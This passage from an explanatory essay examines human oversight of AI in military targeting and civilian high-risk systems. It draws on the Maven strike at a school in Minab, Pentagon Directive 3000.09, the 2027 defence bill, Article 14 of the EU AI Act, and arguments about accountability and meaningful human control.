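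After the strike, Palantir added a different kind of check to Maven. According to Bloomberg, the system can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. Its errors will be largely independent of those in the target's database entry if it compares the entry with new satellite images or public listings, but it will repeat the entry's errors if it only rereads the database. A commander in a hurry could presumably bypass this warning too.

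### One target every few minutes

By 11 March CENTCOM had hit 5,500 targets in about 11 days, or 500 a day. That is one every 2.9 minutes, the same rate as 2,000 targets in four days. On the first day it hit more than 1,000, about twice that rate. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the White House counted more than 13,000 targets over the first 38 days, which works out at one every 4.2 minutes.

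None of these intervals is the time that anyone spent reviewing a target. Many people review targets in parallel, and the military had chosen many of the first day's targets long before the war. The average time available depends on the staff:

review time per target = number of reviewers × hours each can work ÷ number of targets

If members of CENTCOM's civilian-harm team spent only ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets and worked ten hours a day, ten people would finish in under two days, while the one person left on the team would need nearly 17. When the final review takes place 24 to 48 hours before the strike, ten people could finish in time but one could not, however fast the software is. Staffing cuts and a faster tempo therefore multiply each other's effect.

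A faster campaign hits more targets, so it leads to more mistaken strikes even if the reviewers' error rate stays the same. An error rate of only one in a thousand would mean 13 mistaken strikes over 13,000 targets.

The military argues that it needs speed because the enemy is also acting. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said on 11 March that AI tools help leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react" and turn hours or days of work into seconds. Two people familiar with Maven told the Post that the pace had reduced Iran's ability to strike back. If so, it may have saved the lives of Americans, Israelis and people living near the missiles' targets. *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that the advantage of AI extends to "targeting cycles".

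This argument is good when the target is a launcher that will move within the hour, but much weaker when it is a building that had stood in the same place since at least 2013. The attackers chose when the war would start, and they had weeks to look at the building again while planners were adding hundreds of new sites to the list.

### Approval and control

Cooper also promised that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." Humans probably did make the final decision at Minab, which in weapons terminology means they were "in the loop." Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final call, and no published account suggests that software launched the missiles.

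On 16 September 2026, witnesses told a congressional hearing that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. This was probably the hearing that the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission describes in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, with witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university. Rosen and Anderson-Samways similarly argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that software that recommends targets speeds up decisions, and that people short of time can hardly verify its recommendations independently. They add that the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons does not cover such software.

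Edwards's likelihood ratio can test whether an approval amounts to control. It divides the probability of approval if the target is a naval building by the probability of approval if the target is a school. If a reviewer would approve 95% of naval buildings and 5% of schools, the ratio is 19, and approval is strong evidence that the target is lawful. At Minab, whoever approved the strike would presumably have seen the same outdated entry whether the target was a naval building or a school. The ratio would then have been close to 1, and the approval would have added almost no information about which it was.

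The law also requires commanders to do what is feasible to verify their targets, not just approve strikes. As Just Security explains, naval buildings on the same block were a lawful target, and an honest mistake about the building next door is not automatically a crime. But Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concluded in March, based on reports of outdated data, that the United States had failed to take all feasible precautions, and the UN mission later found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. If CNN's sources are right about the warnings, the commanders will find it harder to defend the mistake as reasonable, because they had been told which information needed checking.

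## Laws and policies that require a person in the decision

The two best-known rules on human oversight of AI would hardly have affected the strike on the school in Minab. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, excludes military uses. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 covers weapon systems but not planning software such as Maven, and its least restricted category includes missiles that fly to coordinates people have chosen. Both rules mainly require that systems be designed so a person can understand them and step in, and they seldom require a person to approve a particular action.

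### The Pentagon's standard

The U.S. Department of Defense's DoDD 3000.09, "Autonomy in weapon systems" (2023), requires the design of any weapon with autonomous functions to let the people who command and operate it apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. It also requires people who authorise or operate such weapons to take appropriate care and obey the law of war.

The directive does not define "appropriate", a deliberate choice according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. In 2016 the United States told the United Nations that the right level of judgment depends on the setting in which a weapon operates. For example, a ship's captain might exercise enough judgment by checking that no friendly aircraft are near before switching on a gun that shoots down incoming missiles without anyone approving each shot.

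The directive's categories depend mainly on who selects the target.

| Category | Who selects the target | Person's usual position | Special review by senior officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | A person, who may choose one target or a particular group, such as one formation of tanks | In the loop | No |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon, but a person can stop it | On the loop | Yes, unless it attacks only equipment, such as missiles, to defend a base, ship or vehicle |
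| Other autonomous | The weapon | Out of the loop once it is active | Yes, unless it uses only non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment |

A semi-autonomous weapon may still find and track possible targets by itself, suggest which to attack first and steer itself after launch. A "fire and forget" missile counts as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely that its seeker will detect only the chosen target. A seeker can also detect an unintended target, as a Patriot interceptor's did in 2003 when it found a Navy jet.

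In a borderline case described by Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive doesn't make clear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. If they may, they have to identify which tanks belonged to the formation without a person checking the result.

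A weapon's category can also depend on procedure. Anduril, an American weapons company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator in practice made the final decision on each target. A commander could therefore change the drone's category by changing its orders or settings.

### Review before the weapon reaches a crew

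An autonomous weapon without an exemption needs approval before formal development and again before the military puts it into service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it the first time, and the under secretary for acquisition the second.

They have to verify, among other things, that:

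- the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask for instructions
- its design takes account of the risk to people and objects that are not targets
- testers have tried it under realistic conditions, including an enemy's countermeasures
- its operators understand what it can and cannot do
- engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves

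A substantial change to the algorithms, the targets or the place of use requires a new review.

This kind of oversight suits fast weapons because officials have months to find a flaw that a crew would have seconds to notice. But the exemption for defensive systems covers some of the fastest weapons. A Patriot battery in automatic mode, protecting a base from missiles, would normally be exempt, and that mode contributed to both 2003 shootdowns. Exempt weapons still need testing, trained crews and a legal review, but not these senior officials' approval.

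The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, the defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to report waivers to Congress's defence committees, with the reason and expected duration.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a person in the loop. It defines these weapons as ones that can select and attack targets without further human action, and sets out how to get them approved. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official describes the directive inaccurately, citing it as the basis for saying that people have "always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous functions. Just Security found no reports that the United States had fielded a fully autonomous weapon for offensive use, but also no official statement that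 it had not.

### The order to rewrite the directive

*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, required the Pentagon to update the 2023 directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review the new version every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so the 2023 text may no longer be in force.

The memorandum gives little detail on what should change. The update must ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, but the instruction doesn't mention human judgment. Elsewhere, the memorandum requires AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its results and take corrective action. A drone could meet that definition if a supervisor reviews its attacks afterwards and adjusts its settings.

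The memorandum also removes a check that some companies had tried to keep. Liang recounts that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered suppliers in January to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon retaliated. The White House now wants contracts or other measures to ensure that no company can disable or restrict a system that American forces depend on. There is a good case for this, because a crew shouldn't lose its software during a battle. But it makes the Pentagon's rules more important, since a supplier can no longer refuse a use that those rules permit.

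Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 update as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the revision because the military wants reliable weapons. He thought Congress should write the central role of people into law. Unlike a directive, a statute would bind later defence secretaries until Congress changed it.

### What the defence bill would add

Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would forbid the use of AI to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". This would regulate how people use a weapon as well as how engineers design it. But the bill borrows the directive's undefined phrase, and NOTUS notes that it doesn't spell out what the judgment would involve.

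Its requirements for equipment are more specific. According to Liang, a covered system would have to:

- allow human operators to supervise it
- provide a way to intervene or end an attack
- have a fail-safe that enables manual control
- give its controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets

The records may be the most useful item on this list. A stop control does little for a crew that has ten seconds and no independent information, but records are useful however quickly the decision was made. Without the *Vincennes*'s tapes, investigators would have had to rely on a crew that wrongly remembered the airliner descending.

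The bill would also create a central repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are more common than disasters and can reveal the same fault, but collecting reports of them is not enough to prevent accidents. The 2001 near miss in Japan showed that controllers and TCAS could give pilots conflicting instructions, yet the rules on which to follow were still ambiguous when two aircraft collided over Überlingen the next year. Military crews may also hesitate to report their own mistakes, just as some surgical staff feared being recorded.

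The Pentagon's office of operational test and evaluation would do much of the testing, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. A separate section requires a study of how AI affects soldiers' ability to keep essential skills, a concern Bainbridge raised in 1983.

The House Armed Services Committee's version mostly requires the Pentagon to update its own policy and consider many of the same issues. It also includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, so the two chambers largely agree that incidents should be reported.

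LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records that a vote to begin considering the Senate bill failed in July, 50 to 46, because it needed 60 votes in favour. The two chambers had not agreed on a final law by 8 December 2026, so the committee's rules on supervision and records could change or disappear.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's rule covers civilian systems that the AI Act classes as *high-risk*, such as software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or asylum. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to this work must be able to:

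- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves oddly
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much, which the article calls "automation bias"
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

The human oversight duties in the EU AI Act vary with the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

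Article 14 is one of the few laws that name a psychological bias, and the concern is justified, but being aware of a bias doesn't remove it. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, even very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating less than half the time after a wrong suggestion. Article 14 sets no minimum for how many of a system's errors its overseers must catch. A bank could comply by training its staff and giving them an override button, even if they hardly ever pressed it when they should.

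Most of Article 14 is compatible with a person on the loop, but paragraph 5 requires people in the loop for *remote biometric identification*, in which software identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a station's cameras with a watch list. No one may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it.

The second confirmation adds little if both people make the same mistake. That is likely here, because both may be looking at the same blurred image of a stranger who resembles the suspect.

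In January 2020, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams for a theft he did not commit, after face-recognition software matched his driving-licence photograph to a still from a shop's security video. Kashmir Hill of The New York Times reported that a security contractor had also picked him out of a set of photographs. The contractor had not seen the theft and had only watched the same video, so her confirmation did not give the police a second source of evidence.

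The Act's preamble allows the person operating the system to be one of the two checkers, and suggests that an automatic log of their separate checks may be enough. It doesn't require them to use different evidence. A police force that wanted a better check could give the second person other images, or ask where the suspect was at the time.

The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a deportation, and the authorities working in them are among the most likely users of the technology. The rule also does not cover software that only confirms a claimed identity, such as a passport gate that compares a traveller with their passport photograph.

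None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as lifts and toys.

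### Who can fairly be blamed?

One reason to require a person in a decision is to have someone who can answer for it. The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that autonomous weapons would leave no such person. A war can be fought justly, in his view, only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He considered three candidates:

1. The programmers may have warned that the weapon would sometimes attack the wrong target. If it also learns from experience, they cannot predict everything it will do.
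2. The commander ordered the weapon into action, but the more it chooses for itself, the less the order determines whom it kills.
3. The machine made the choice, but it cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it.

Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who can also act on their own without being fully responsible for what they do. He concluded that using the weapons would be unethical.

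The usual reply is that the commander remains responsible, because the commander chooses whether to use a weapon. The Pentagon takes this position. The official who spoke to NOTUS placed responsibility for any AI tool with "the human operator and the chain of command".

This reply works well for risks the commander knows about. If tests show that a weapon attacks the wrong target once in 1,000 engagements, and a commander approves 1,000 of them, the chance of at least one attack on a wrong target is about 63%. The commander can't predict which attack will go wrong. An artillery officer can't predict where each shell will land either, but still has to decide whether firing near a village is acceptable.

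Holding the commander responsible works less well if the weapon fails in a way that no test revealed and the commander had no reason to expect. A government can still declare the commander responsible, but Sparrow objects that this would be unfair. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how predictable the weapon is, which is a good argument for the directive's tests and for a new review after every substantial change.

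Putting a person beside the machine can also make the unfairness worse. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argued that the human operator nearest an automated system may take the blame despite having had little control over what happened, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

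The Patriot battalion officer in 2003 fits this description well, because an Army board recommended reprimanding him although he had followed his training.

In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also set the car's built-in emergency braking to turn off when Uber's software was driving. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone, and the NTSB thought an attentive driver would probably have avoided the collision.

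Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. Vasquez, the driver, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had some control and failed to use it, so she bore some blame. But Uber had assigned one person to watch a machine that usually needed no help, a job Bainbridge had called impossible. The NTSB criticised the company for doing little to keep its drivers attentive.

Article 26 of the AI Act offers some protection against this by requiring employers to give overseers authority and support. An overseer with 30 seconds for each case could argue that the employer had not done so.

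### When oversight rules excuse a bad system

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks these rules can do harm even when nobody is looking for a scapegoat. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some forbade fully automated decisions, some let officials overrule the software, and others required human involvement to be meaningful. He argued that most of them assumed people could recognise when an algorithm is wrong, which experiments show they do badly.

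A policy that requires human oversight gives false reassurance if people cannot provide that oversight. An agency can buy software too unreliable to use alone and defend the purchase by pointing to the official who reviews its output. The vendor can blame that official for the errors. Without the policy, the agency might have had to show that the software was good enough, or not use it.

Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case, and the agency would need approval to proceed.

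Green's evidence concerns government decisions about individuals, and human oversight does not fail everywhere. The radiologists in the MASAI trial rejected most of the recalls that its software would have suggested for the highest-risk women. It took a trial to find this out, which supports Green's remedy. The Pentagon's review partly resembles that remedy, since officials must verify that testers have demonstrated the controls and training before a weapon enters service. But the public does not see the results, and the officials who approve the weapon work for the department that wants it.

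### From control to command

Campaigners against autonomous weapons have long wanted a stronger standard than appropriate judgment. In 2013 a British group called Article 36 popularised the phrase *meaningful human control*, which still has no agreed definition. In 2015 Horowitz and Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, proposed three elements: people make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the setting to judge whether the attack is lawful; and the weapon has been tested and they have been properly trained.

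The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave a more abstract definition in 2018, with two conditions. A system must respond to the reasons that matter to the people responsible for it, such as whether a building contains civilians. Its actions must also be traceable to at least one person who understands what it can do and their own moral responsibility for it. Neither condition requires a person to operate the system directly, and a system in which a person approves every shot without information could fail both.

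Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, want to replace the phrase "meaningful human control". They argue that "control" assumes machines with little autonomy and people who manage them closely, and that it will hold back armed forces as one soldier comes to direct many robots. They also note that the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons now uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

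One model for controlling drones is *mission command*, which many Western armies say they follow. A commander explains the purpose of an operation, the result wanted and the acceptable risk. Subordinates then decide how to achieve that result, within set rules, while the commander monitors progress. An officer using this model with drones would tell a group of them what to achieve, where and under what limits, without approving each move.

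"Command" describes such an arrangement more accurately than "control", which wrongly implies that one soldier can supervise 50 drones individually. But mission command depends on trust between people who understand the purpose of their orders, and Hepworth and colleagues themselves judge that several of its principles apply to machines only in some contexts.

Accountability is the hardest part to transfer. A lieutenant who departs from the plan can explain why, refuse an unlawful order and face a court martial for a crime. A drone cannot be punished, so the officer in command would also have to answer for its choices. Sparrow's objection to blaming the commander would be stronger here, because the arrangement is meant to let the machine choose more for itself. An army that adopted this arrangement could answer the objection only by testing the drones under the kinds of orders officers would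 actually give and forbidding orders the tests had not covered.
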